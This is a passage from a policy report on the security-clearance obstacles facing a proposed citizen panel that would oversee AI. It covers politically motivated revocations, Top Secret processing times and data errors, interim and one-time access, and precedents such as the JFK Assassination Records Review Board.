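The Trump administration has tested these limits by withdrawing clearances from its opponents and critics. In March 2025 the President ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by a list of people, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented the whistleblower whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to his first impeachment.

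Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades and needed it to advise clients from the military and the intelligence agencies. The agencies revoked it without assessing him individually or giving him a chance to respond. He sued, and the government argued that *Egan* prevented the court from hearing the case.

On December 23, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that it could hear all of Zaid's claims because he was challenging the lack of any process, not an expert's judgment about him. It also found that he was likely to succeed on several of them and issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from applying the March order to him while the lawsuit continues. The injunction does not protect the other people on the list.

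The government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 and appealed. According to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*, the government left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke his clearance again for new reasons. He might find a second revocation much harder to challenge if it followed an individual assessment.

#### The law firms

Trump also issued orders against four law firms: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Among other penalties, the orders suspended the clearances of the firms' lawyers. All four firms won in the district court in 2025. In March 2026 the government told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals but soon changed its mind, and the court let the appeals continue (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*).

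The appeals court heard arguments on May 14. Paul Clement, the firms' lawyer, argued that the President had bypassed the executive branch's usual careful analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The government's lawyer argued that courts could not review a revocation, whatever the reason for it. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that those reasons included race, religion and a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

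One of the three judges, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but in August the ACLU of D.C.'s web page tracking Zaid's appeal, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), still listed no decision. If the government wins on the clearance question, panelists could lose the protection Zaid obtained.

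#### Former officials

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced on social media that 37 more people would lose their clearances. Some of them had worked on matters that angered Trump, such as the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election on his behalf, according to the Associated Press article *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

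Frank Kendall ran the Air Force under Biden and has publicly criticized Trump. On August 7, 2026, a Pentagon spokesman posted that Kendall had lost his access for disclosing classified information about Air Force One to a media outlet. Newspapers had quoted Kendall's concerns about how quickly the government had modified a jet from Qatar for the President's use. Kendall denies revealing anything classified and has said he will sue.

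Zaid, who now represents Kendall, told Military Times (*Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026) that the Pentagon had not specified what Kendall had allegedly disclosed. Kendall had received no statement of reasons, and his only notice was the social media post. Kendall may have a harder case than Zaid because the Pentagon accuses him of a particular breach, which a court might treat as a judgment about the risk he poses. The planned lawsuit will include other people who lost their clearances after January 2025.

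### Executive control over the panel

These disputes support a serious objection to any oversight panel that needs clearances. The executive branch could choose its own overseers by refusing clearances to people it disliked, even if a lottery had picked the candidates. It could also revoke a panelist's clearance after the panelist criticized an agency, as critics say it did with Kendall.

An administration could do this more carefully than it did in March 2025 by sending every panelist through normal vetting and having adjudicators refuse its critics over old debts or relatives abroad. Each file would contain an individual judgment about risk, which courts can't review under *Egan* and *Lee*. To get into court, a rejected panelist would need evidence of a flaw in the process, such as a false report to investigators. The nurse would be unlikely to have that evidence, or the money for a long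 lawsuit.

Selective refusals might change the panel's overall balance only slightly. Suppose half of 100 potential panelists distrust the administration, and it refuses eight of these critics and nobody else. That 8% refusal rate would be about the same as the CIA's in 2015. Critics would still make up 42 of the remaining 92, so a panel of 20 drawn from that group would have about nine critics instead of ten. To have a larger effect, the administration would have to refuse so many people that outsiders would probably notice. It could do more damage by removing one or two panelists whom the others relied on.

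Congress could make it harder to block panelists through the clearance process by writing the rules for them into law. Instead of allowing refusal on "any doubt", the statute could list the facts that justify one and require the government to prove them. It could set a deadline for each decision and automatically send late cases to an independent reviewer. It could also let panelists keep working on unclassified material while they appealed, so that a refusal did not immediately silence them.

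The reviewer would need more independence than DOHA offers. DOHA's judges are Defense Department lawyers designated by the department's general counsel, though the directive requires them to be able to decide impartially. Their rulings also do not always bind the Secretary of Defense, who can refuse or revoke a clearance without the usual hearing by personally determining that national security does not permit one. The directive makes that determination conclusive.

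A president could still challenge such a law. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court traced control over classified information to the President's powers under the Constitution, which Congress cannot remove by statute. But Congress has required procedures for clearance decisions and barred current drug users from holding clearances. Those laws are only partial precedents because they do not force a president to share secrets. Deadlines, written reasons and fair hearings would probably be easier to defend in court than a rule that let an outside reviewer grant a clearance over the President's objection.

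Congress could also give officials less to gain from refusing someone, without limiting the President's power to refuse. A second lottery could fill each vacant seat, so that officials never picked the replacement. The panel could also publish how many people the government had refused and under which guidelines. Congress would need to take more care with deadlines, because if they were shorter than ordinary vetting takes, the government would miss them even when acting in good faith, and nobody could tell obstruction from a backlog.

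## How long a clearance takes

A fair deadline for clearing panelists would have to allow for normal vetting times. The averages officials reported for Top Secret cases in 2026 range from 57 to 243 days, mainly because they cover different parts of the process and different groups of applicants.

### What each figure measures

The shortest times cover only the background investigation. The end-to-end time also covers initiation, when the sponsor checks the form and sends it to the investigators, and adjudication. The end-to-end time is the one that matters for panelists, because they can't see classified files until an adjudicator has found them eligible.

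Many figures also leave out the slowest cases. In 2004 Congress told agencies to measure the fastest 90% of cases, and for two decades the official averages excluded the rest. Officials began counting every investigation with the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 3* (2026), which covers April to June. They acknowledged that this makes vetting look slower but said it "more accurately captures reality".

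Some averages cover the whole government, while others cover only contractors. The table gives the latest figures of each kind, in days.

| Part of the process | Applicants | Cases counted | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | Anyone DCSA investigates | Fastest 90% | April to June 2026 | 67 | 49 |
| Investigation only | Anyone DCSA investigates | All | April to June 2026 | 82 | 57 |
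| End-to-end | Whole government | Fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| End-to-end | Contractors | Fastest 90% | October to December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| End-to-end | Contractors | All | Reported in September 2026 | 243 | 197 |

The first three rows come from the council's report. The fourth comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), and the last from figures a DCSA official presented to an advisory committee, as ClearanceJobs reported in September. The council's report has no government-wide, end-to-end average that includes the slowest cases.

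The government-wide figures of 148 and 85 days may be too low. Jones pointed out in *DCSA Processing Times* that both numbers had appeared as projections in the Performance Accountability Council's previous report, so either the forecasts were exactly right or the council did not replace them with measured results. The last quarter with clearly measured results is October to December 2025, when Top Secret cases took 205 days and Secret cases 92, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics, FY2026-Q2* (2026).

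The forecast for Top Secret may have relied on an investigation time that the Performance Accountability Council later revised. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report, FY2026 Quarter 2* (2026) gave an investigation time of 57 days for the first quarter of 2026, down from 108 the quarter before. The next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. If the investigation time fell only from 108 days to 90 and nothing else changed, the end-to-end time would have been about 187 days instead of 148.

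Even 148 and 85 days would be about twice the council's targets, which are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. Officials described the new end-to-end targets as "aspirational" in the Performance Accountability Council's *FY2023 Q4 Personnel Vetting*. No law sets a deadline. According to Jones, Congress repealed an older 60-day standard in December 2023, and its replacement does not specify a number of days.

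### Where contractors' time goes

A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes an average of 20 days to initiate, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. The averages for Secret are 21, 59 and 117 days. Contractors now wait longer for adjudication than for the investigation, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the total wait.

Contractors also wait longer than other applicants. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of contractors' Secret cases took 64 days longer than the government-wide average. The gap for Top Secret cases was 22 days. Adjudication may explain much of the difference. DCSA decides cases for the Defense Department and its contractors, but most other agencies decide their own employees' cases. According to Jones, adjudicating Top Secret cases took an average of 40 days government-wide in the summer of 2025, excluding the slowest tenth.

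A panelist's wait could therefore depend on who sponsors the panel. Panelists employed by a research institute under contract would probably wait as long as other contractors do. An agency that appointed them as special government employees might decide their cases faster, so Congress should check how quickly an agency decides clearance cases before choosing it as the sponsor.

### Time that the averages leave out

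Official processing times have not always included the time applicants spend on the form. In GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), officials from five agencies estimated that people typically take 3 to 10 days to complete it and another 2 to 5 to correct any mistakes. DCSA finds errors in about 5% of applications, but the U.S. Agency for International Development found them in 50%. ODNI planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. It is not clear whether the latest figures include it.

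The averages don't cover separate approval for SCI either. Minutes from a March meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security (NISPPAC, 2026) describe an Air Force pilot program that cut processing times for contractors' SCI access by 60 to 80%. Contractors complained that they had spent more than a year asking the military departments to fix this stage.

They also reported waiting 12 to 18 months for the government to accredit secure facilities. If a panel needed its own rooms for reading classified files, its members might therefore be cleared before the rooms were ready. The panel could avoid this by borrowing space the government had already accredited.

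### Errors in the official data

Older figures made parts of the process look faster than they were. In its December 2025 audit, GAO checked 42 statistics on processing times and found 36 inaccurate, 14 of them by 20% or more.

DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors with a single mistake. When it calculated averages for the fastest 90% of cases, it removed the slowest 10% separately for each phase. It should have removed the 10% with the longest end-to-end times and used the remaining cases for every average. Under DCSA's method, a case with a very long investigation and a quick adjudication would drop out of the investigation average but still lower the adjudication average.

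This made every phase look shorter. At the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, the official average for adjudication was 8 days, but GAO calculated 14. The mistake also led ODNI to wrongly conclude that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractors.

DCSA calculated times this way from fiscal 2020 to 2024, which affected the data on 95% of the clearances the government completed. The end-to-end averages should be more reliable than the times for each phase, because DCSA appears to have excluded the right cases when calculating them. DCSA corrected the method at the start of fiscal 2025, before it collected any of the figures in the table. GAO examined only seven agencies and one quarter, so its 86% is not an error rate for the whole government.

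Newer figures still conflict. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives average investigation times of 67 days for Top Secret and 49 for Secret in the spring of 2026. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics, FY2026-Q3* (2026) gives 60 and 40 for the same quarter. Jones also found that the council had lowered an earlier Secret end-to-end average from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change. Differences of a week or two between published figures are too small for a panel's organizers to rely on.

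### The backlog

DCSA's backlog of open investigations is the best-documented cause of delay. It peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to Overbaugh. It fell for several years, then started rising again in 2023 and reached just over 290,000 in September 2024. Top Secret investigations took an average of 169 days at the time, more than twice the 80-day goal, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*.

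The agency formed a special team to reduce the backlog, which fell to 222,700 cases by April 2025, DVIDS reported. By January 2026 it was down to about 100,000, which Overbaugh called an all-time low.

DCSA handled about 541,000 initial investigations at the Secret and Top Secret levels in the year to March 2026. At that pace, a backlog of 290,000 cases is more than six months of work, and one of 100,000 is a little over two months. New applicants might not wait that long, because DCSA can take cases out of order, but investigation times have roughly followed the size of the backlog.

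DCSA aimed to reduce the backlog to about 80,000 cases by the end of September 2026, but the backlog grew. For the quarter that ended in June, the council's main report gives 121,000 cases, and its supplement gives more than 152,000. Neither explains the difference. A footnote in the supplement states that its count covers only initial cases, so the count appears to exclude the 27,000 investigations the supplement mentions that followed up alerts from continuous vetting. Including them only in the higher total would have accounted for most of the gap.

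Both documents report a growing backlog. The follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 during the quarter, and the military and other agencies also submitted more new requests. The council warned that investigations could slow as a result. People who apply in late 2026 may therefore wait longer than the averages in the table, which mostly describe applications from months earlier.

### Other causes of delay

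#### Staff

According to a post on the ClearanceJobs blog, DCSA responded to the 2024 backlog by increasing the number of its own field investigators by 13% and authorizing 70% more overtime for federal investigators that year. It also had more than 500 contract investigators in the pipeline.

Faster investigations then created a queue for the adjudicators. A DCSA adviser told NISPPAC that 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were waiting for a decision in March 2026. The adviser expected adjudication times to improve significantly by the next quarter. But the contractor figures reported in September still showed adjudication taking about four months. Some of that reflects the switch to counting every case, so the wait may have grown less than it seems.

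#### Government shutdowns

DCSA warned that the fall 2025 federal shutdown would halt or severely limit contractor investigations and interim decisions, according to a news story reposted on a forum as *BI industry could take up to “3 months*.

From November 3, DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025) required a federal agency to confirm, by name, which new contractor applicants needed clearances for work that could legally continue during the shutdown. An AI oversight panel might not qualify unless Congress had declared its work essential. A shutdown could also delay the whole panel at once, including the reserves, so drawing extra names in the lottery would not prevent the delay.

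#### The late computer system

In 2015 two cyberattacks on OPM exposed the vetting files of more than 22 million people. The next year the Defense Department began building the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) to replace OPM's old systems. It planned to finish NBIS in 2019 but now expects to finish by the end of September 2027.

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the department spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. The project has no analysis of which risks could delay it most, and at least 46% of its milestones slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

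Officials are counting on NBIS to decide more of the simple cases automatically, but they have to rely on older software until it is ready. In 2024 computer outages slowed clearances across the system, and a fault in one program delayed some adjudications, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024). Top Secret cases that the fault did not affect spent an average of 20 days in adjudication. That figure dates from before DCSA corrected its method, but it suggests adjudicators can work much faster than they do now.

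#### Cases with problems to resolve

Problems such as debts and foreign ties take extra time to resolve. If DCSA decides to issue a contractor a statement of reasons, DOHA's lawyers review the draft first. DOHA's director told NISPPAC that they completed 95% of these reviews in under 45 days. In one year they reviewed 1,024 drafts and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors. The reviews delay cases but spare some applicants from answering false allegations.

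Important work doesn't guarantee a quick clearance. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

### Why an average is a poor guide for a panel

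An average can be misleading when a few cases take much longer than the rest. If nine applicants wait 100 days and a tenth waits 600, the average is 150 days, although no one waited 150 days. The average for the fastest 90% is 100 days, which matches what those nine applicants waited but leaves out the 600-day case.

The investigation times for April to June 2026 follow a similar pattern. Judging from the averages for all cases and for the fastest 90%, the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days for Top Secret and 129 for Secret. Either number could be off by about ten days because the published averages are rounded. The slowest tenth took roughly three times as long as the others, even before adjudication. The nurse's investigation could be quick, or her mother-in-law in Bogotá could put her in the slow group, and she can't tell from the averages which is more likely.

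The problem is worse for a group, because a panel cannot start at full strength until its last member is cleared. Suppose each of 20 panelists independently has a 90% chance of being cleared by a certain date. The chance that all 20 are ready is only about 12%. To raise that to 95%, each panelist would need a chance of more than 99.7%. The organizers would therefore need to know how long the slowest fraction of 1% of cases take, and they can learn very little about that from the averages.

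If the organizers vetted 25 people for 20 seats, the chance of having enough cleared by that date would rise to about 97%. But seating the first 20 to be cleared would favor people with simple histories. The calculation also does not account for a shutdown or a computer failure that delayed everybody.

The averages also cover only cases that finished during the period, so they can improve while some applicants wait longer. In March 2026 DCSA was trying to quickly close new cases that needed no further inquiry. That would reduce the average adjudication time even if people with complicated files waited just as long. When adjudicators later finished the old cases, the average would rise, even if new applicants were getting faster decisions. This may be one reason contractors' adjudication times looked so long in September.

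The council's reports give no medians or percentiles. ClearanceJobs estimated that most Secret clearances take 60 to 150 days and most Top Secret investigations take 120 to 240 days. It did not explain how it got those ranges. It added that many candidates wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret.

To plan, the organizers would need to know how many days it took for 50%, 90% and 99% of applicants to receive a decision, with separate figures for people who had never held a clearance and for those with a problem to resolve. They would also need to know how many applicants gave up before a decision, since averages of completed cases may leave them out. Agencies already record when each phase of a case starts and ends, and they gave GAO many of those records for its audit. Congress could require agencies to publish the full range of waiting times without asking them to collect much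 new data.

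## Interim clearances and one-time access

Panelists might be able to see classified files before a final decision on their clearances. The government can grant an interim clearance, which is temporary eligibility based on early checks, during the investigation. People often confuse it with two other shortcuts. A preliminary determination lets someone start a job before vetting ends, but does not by itself give access to classified files. One-time access lets someone who already has a clearance see material above their clearance level for a particular event or short project.

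### What the terms mean

"Interim clearance" is the common name for temporary eligibility to see classified information. The main rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 8 (SEAD 8), ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), which replaced standards from 1997. Agencies can also use SEAD 8 to temporarily raise a cleared person to a higher level, allow one-time access, or put someone in a sensitive job before vetting ends. In each case, they must find that doing so is in the national security interest.

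Preliminary determinations are part of the government's effort to hire faster. In *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, OPM planned to use data on which agencies had adopted them to decide where to press for change. People understandably confuse them with interim clearances, because RAND's guide for applicants puts both at the same step, after the questionnaire and fingerprints but before the background investigation.

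| | Interim clearance | Preliminary determination | One-time access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | SEAD 8, plus the industrial security rules for contractors | Federal vetting policy, applied by the hiring agency | SEAD 8, plus each department's own rules |
| Early checks | Questionnaire and government records, with nothing that casts doubt on the person | Clean form, fingerprints and the most informative record checks | In the Defense Department, an existing clearance one level lower |
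| Time limit | One year for contractors, unless the government extends it | Lasts while the full investigation continues | A short project, course or visit, then a 365-day wait before another |
| What it allows | Most classified information up to the level granted | Starting work, without classified files | Material one level above the person's clearance |

### How officials decide on an interim clearance

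According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency routinely considers granting an interim clearance to everyone whom a cleared contractor submits for vetting. A panelist who worked for a cleared research institute would therefore be considered without having to request one.

An agency that appointed panelists directly might have to justify the early access. Federal regulations republished on the website CustomsMobile still contain the older standards, which allow temporary eligibility only when someone must perform official functions before the investigation and adjudication are complete. The standards cover contractors, grantees and "other individuals", so panelists could qualify. Congress could help by stating in the law creating the panel that the panel's work cannot wait for full vetting.

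The process is short. The nurse would submit her SF-86 and fingerprints, and an official in DCSA's adjudication branch would check her answers against government files and databases. The official would decide at about the time the investigation opened, before anyone had interviewed her or called her references.

The standard is otherwise the same as for a final clearance, but for contractor employees the eCFR also requires that there be no evidence of adverse information that calls their eligibility into question. Non-citizens cannot get temporary eligibility.

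In practice, an unresolved problem usually stops an interim clearance, even if it would not stop a final one. An adjudicator with a complete file can weigh an old debt against proof of repayment, or a relative abroad against an investigator's report on the relationship. The official making the interim decision has little more than the form and database search results. If these leave any doubt, it is safer to wait for the investigation.

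The nurse's credit card debt might not delay her clearance, since her credit report should show that she paid it. Her mother-in-law in Bogotá could be more of a problem. The nurse can write on the form that her mother-in-law is a retired shopkeeper, but nobody has checked that at this stage.

#### If the answer is no

When DCSA declines to grant an interim clearance, the investigation continues, and the applicant may well receive a final clearance. But the applicant cannot appeal the interim decision, and DCSA does not have to give a reason for it, according to ClearanceJobs' *What Is an Interim Security Clearance*. Applicants can try to find out the reason by requesting their records under the Privacy Act.

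DCSA can also withdraw an interim clearance if investigators later find something damaging. Under the industrial security rules, a withdrawal does not count as a denial or revocation, and the person cannot appeal it.

This makes interim clearances poorly suited to a panel that may have to criticize the government. An official could keep a troublesome panelist from seeing classified files for months without writing a statement of reasons or facing a judge. If Congress required prompt notice and reasons for suspensions, it should also require them when an agency declines or withdraws an interim clearance.

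### What interim holders still cannot see

An interim Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Secret files, but not to Restricted Data, NATO information, or communications security information, which concerns the codes and equipment that protect government messages. Contractor employees need a final Secret clearance to see any of the three.

An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Top Secret files. It also gives access to the three special categories at the Secret and Confidential levels, but only for people who already have a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation, which hardly any panelists would have. A panel studying whether an AI system could help someone design a nuclear weapon might therefore have to wait for final clearances, even if all its members had interim Top Secret clearances.

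The rules for SCI and special access programs are less definite. The authority that controls the material decides whether to admit someone with temporary eligibility. Jones notes in *Interim Security Clearance* that many programs keep people out until their vetting is complete.

Interim clearances can also be difficult to transfer between agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists an interim clearance among the reasons another agency will probably require further processing before accepting someone's eligibility. An intelligence agency might therefore not yet show its reports on foreign AI programs to panel members with interim clearances from the Defense Department.

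An interim clearance for a contractor employee expires after a year unless the government extends it. Top Secret clearances for contractors have recently taken about eight months on average, so most panelists with an interim clearance would probably have a final decision before it expired.

### How often and how quickly

Trade websites and lawyers often repeat an unofficial estimate that the government declines 20% to 30% of interim requests, but no agency appears to have published a rate that supports it.

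The closest official numbers are from fiscal 2017, when the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, processed 152,453 requests for investigations and made 91,967 interim determinations, as ClearanceJobs reported. The ratio of determinations to requests, 60%, is not an approval rate, because the determinations may have included decisions to decline, and many of the requests could have been reinvestigations of people who already had clearances and did not need an interim.

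How long an interim clearance takes is also poorly documented. Jones found no reliable official figure and advised readers to distrust anyone who gives one.

#### Times for preliminary determinations

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 days for high-risk ones, according to the government's Performance Accountability Council. The moderate-risk category includes Secret cases and the high-risk category includes Top Secret cases, but both can also include jobs that need no clearance. The averages are therefore at best a rough guide to how quickly an interim clearance might arrive.

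The moderate-risk average rose to 26 days in the last quarter of 2025, which included the federal shutdown, and dropped to 8 days the following quarter. The high-risk average stayed between 17 and 28 days over two years.

These figures come from patchy data. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* acknowledges that agencies collect the numbers by hand and measure them inconsistently. Only about half of agencies responded in the previous quarter, though 30 could report by mid-2026, up from two in fiscal 2024.

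The council's targets for the end of fiscal 2028 are 25 days for moderate-risk cases and 45 days for most high-risk cases. The reported averages are already about half as long. Either the targets are easy to meet, or the agencies that report their times are faster than the rest.

The council estimates, from the same incomplete data, that about 80% of workers being vetted can start their jobs before a final decision. Panelists could probably start within a month or so of submitting their forms, if their sponsor used preliminary determinations and their records raised no concerns. While they waited for a final decision, all members, including those without an interim clearance, could learn how AI systems work and question company employees about unclassified evidence.

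### Problems that early checks missed

In the fall of 2017, Daniel Payne, the director of the Defense Security Service, warned that murderers, rapists and pedophiles were getting access to classified information through interim clearances. House Oversight Democrats' *Cummings Investigates Alarming Report of Violent Criminals Being Given Security Clearances* (2017) describes how Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, then wrote to the White House and three agencies about the practice.

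The service replied in October with the letter that broke down 486 refusals by reason. The letter, published by House Oversight Democrats, shows that the service had granted interim clearances to 165 of the people refused. Of those, 151 had undisclosed problems that the initial checks had missed. Investigators found these problems only by completing the investigation, according to the Democrats' *Cummings Asks Gowdy to Subpoena White House for Documents Withheld*.

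The 92% figure covers only the small group of 165 people who held interim clearances and were later refused. The letter does not describe the many interim holders who went on to pass, so the figure does not show what share of all interim holders were hiding something. The early checks did some good, since officials had declined to give interim clearances to the other 321 people, about two-thirds of everyone who eventually failed.

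The service made about 200,000 interim decisions in three years, according to House Oversight Democrats (2018). The 165 cases equal about one in 1,200 of those decisions. The true share of mistaken grants was probably higher, because the 200,000 include interims that officials declined, and the 165 leave out people refused before 2017, people still waiting for a decision, and people who left their jobs before their cases ended. Jones notes that the service separately reported withdrawing 143 interim clearances, mostly because of false answers or damaging information that emerged later.

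These figures show how often the government later decided that it should not have trusted someone, not how often secrets leaked. Some of those people may have protected every secret they saw. The danger also depends on how long they had access, so faster investigations reduce it. According to Jones, a Top Secret clearance took 411 days before reforms cut the time to 141 by early 2021. Under the old system, someone with a hidden problem could have read classified files for more than a year.

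Because officials making interim decisions rely so heavily on the questionnaire, an applicant who admits to a problem may have to wait, while one who conceals the same problem may get access early. Investigators may catch the lie later, but the honest applicant is worse off for several months. This is another weakness of interim decisions, and it matters more for a panel chosen by lottery. The organizers should explain it plainly to panelists and make sure that nobody loses a seat, pay or influence for lack of an interim clearance.

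They could also limit the damage from a mistakenly granted clearance by starting interim holders on the least sensitive files they need. A panel has more freedom to do this than a defense company that has hired someone to work on a particular classified project.

### One-time access

In the Defense Department, one-time access is for people who already have a clearance, so a citizen without one could not use it to hear a single classified briefing. A training course from USALearning, a government training site, describes it as access one level above a person's current eligibility, typically for a short-term project, a course or a visit to another organization. Only government personnel can get it, and they must wait 365 days between uses.

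The nurse could not use one-time access in her first weeks on the panel, because she would not yet have a clearance. It might help later, if she had a Secret clearance and the panel needed a briefing on one Top Secret matter. She would probably have to be a special government employee rather than work for a contractor. Even then, she could attend only one such briefing a year, and a standing panel would soon need more.

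Some outsiders seem to have received access for a single event without holding a clearance, including state election officials whom federal agencies briefed. Federal Computer Week reported that DIUx, a Pentagon office that worked with technology companies, had used a "24-hour clearance" to bring company staff into classified discussions, and described it as a little-known provision of existing regulations. ClearanceJobs looked into the report but could not identify the provision, and DIUx did not answer its questions.

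The DIUx case is therefore poor evidence of a general right to brief outsiders. It does suggest that an agency can sometimes arrange access for a particular person when it wants to. Congress could make such access more dependable for the panel by authorizing short briefings for named panelists after a records check and a signed secrecy agreement.

### The January 2025 memorandum

A president can grant clearances much faster than any of these procedures allow. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump issued the *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances for Executive Office of the President Personnel* (Federal Register, 2025), which ordered interim Top Secret and SCI clearances for people hired to work in that office. The White House Counsel, the President's chief legal adviser, would supply a list of names. Everyone on it would immediately receive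 an interim clearance for up to six months, along with access to the buildings and technology they needed.

The memorandum set no minimum checks and no criteria for choosing the names. The Counsel could add people to the list or revoke anyone's interim clearance. Orpett (2025) pointed out in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* that the memorandum granted the highest level of clearance without full investigations.

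Perez, Cohen and Lillis report in *Trump grants temporary security clearances to officials who have not been fully vetted* that national security lawyers called the move unusual, if not unprecedented. Some of the incoming officials had never had access to classified information and would normally have needed at least a review of their questionnaire and some other basic information before getting an interim clearance. Others had been through some vetting but had never taken the polygraph required for the intelligence agencies' classified network.

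Trump blamed the Biden administration for a backlog of cases. People briefed on the matter told Perez and colleagues that Trump's own transition team was partly responsible, because it had waited about a month after the election to sign the agreements the FBI needed to start work. By the inauguration the FBI had hundreds of applications to process, and it temporarily reassigned dozens of agents to help. ClearanceJobs considered the backlog relatively minor by historical standards.

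A Defense One (2025) commentary called the memorandum an "end-run" for people Trump liked, on the same day that he stripped clearances from others he disliked. A former official who had worked on clearances under both Trump and Biden objected that foreign intelligence services might share less intelligence with the United States if they thought unvetted people would read it. The official gave no example of an ally that had already held something back.

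The administration had a reasonable argument that a new White House cannot function if its staff are locked out of the building. But that is a better argument for quick, limited checks than for no checks. Some people on the list might also have been able to start on unclassified work while the FBI cleared its backlog.

The memorandum is strong evidence that vetting is slow partly by choice. A president who wanted an AI oversight panel to start immediately could order interim clearances for its members, including access to SCI, even though the ordinary rules leave decisions about SCI access to the agencies that control the information. In his first term, Trump had also ordered clearances for more than two dozen individuals, according to congressional testimony cited by Perez and colleagues.

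A panel should be reluctant to rely on such an order. The six-month limit is shorter than the average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, so some members could lose access before their vetting finished unless the president renewed it. The memorandum also states that it creates no legal rights, so panelists under a similar order would have little legal recourse if the White House removed their access after an unwelcome finding.

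## Private citizens cleared for commissions and public tasks

The government has several times cleared outsiders to do public jobs. The closest precedents for an AI oversight panel are a board of five citizens who released secret files on the Kennedy assassination, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, and state election officials who needed intelligence about foreign hackers.

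### The Assassination Records Review Board

By 1992 many government records on the 1963 assassination of President John F. Kennedy were still secret. Congress concluded that the usual disclosure rules had failed, so it created an independent agency, the Assassination Records Review Board, to oversee the records' release.

The *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* required the board's five members to be "impartial private citizens". They could not work for any branch of the government or have taken part in an earlier official inquiry into the assassination. They also needed a high national reputation in their professions, and they had to include at least one historian and one lawyer. The President nominated them after considering names from national associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them. Four of the five were trained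 historians.

The citizens on the board could order the release of a record unless clear and convincing evidence showed that it met one of the act's grounds for delay, such as exposing an intelligence agent who still needed protection. The President could overrule the board on executive branch records, but had to do so personally and within 30 days, and give a written reason that the public could read.

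#### Clearances before confirmation

Under the act, the government had to clear the nominees "in an accelerated manner subject to the standard procedures". Congress was therefore asking the government to give them priority without changing the standard for granting a clearance. Nominees had to qualify for their clearances before a Senate committee considered them, and the board's staff had to qualify before the board could approve them.

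This meant that all the members could read classified files from their first day. It also meant that the President could have replaced a nominee who failed vetting without disrupting the board's work.

The board still started late. *Establishment of the Review Board and Definition of "Assassination Record"*, a chapter of its final report, describes the delays. President George H. W. Bush signed the act in October 1992 and had 90 days to nominate members, but he left office without nominating any. President Clinton nominated them in September 1993, and they took their oaths on April 11, 1994, about 15 months later than Congress had intended.

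The chapter does not report how long their clearances took. About seven months passed between the nominations and the swearing-in, but this included Senate hearings and votes, so the vetting itself probably took less time, unless some of it happened before Clinton announced the names.

#### A slow start for the staff

The board's staff needed Top Secret clearances, and its offices had to be secure enough to store classified files. Congress did not appropriate money for the board until October 1994. To protect the board's independence, Congress had also barred it from hiring or borrowing employees of other federal agencies, so it could not fill its early vacancies with cleared officials on loan.

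The Review Board did not have enough staff to begin reviewing records until early 1995, more than two years after the act became law. Clearances caused only part of the delay, and the board did not estimate how much. But an AI panel would face the same choice between hiring its own staff, who would have to wait for clearances, and borrowing agency staff, who could start sooner but might be reluctant to criticize their permanent employers.

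The act also started the board's term too early. The term ran for two years from enactment, with an optional third year, so only about six months of the original term remained when the members were sworn in. Congress had to restart the term in 1994 and extend it again in 1997. A law creating an AI panel could avoid this problem by starting members' terms only when enough of them have clearances.

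#### What the board saw

Agencies sent the Review Board tens of thousands of pages that they wanted to withhold. The board's staff could not always understand the code names and informant numbers in the records, so they also asked for background files. Most of these requests went to the FBI and CIA, and others went to the Secret Service, the State Department and the National Security Agency. The board reported that the agencies answered every request.

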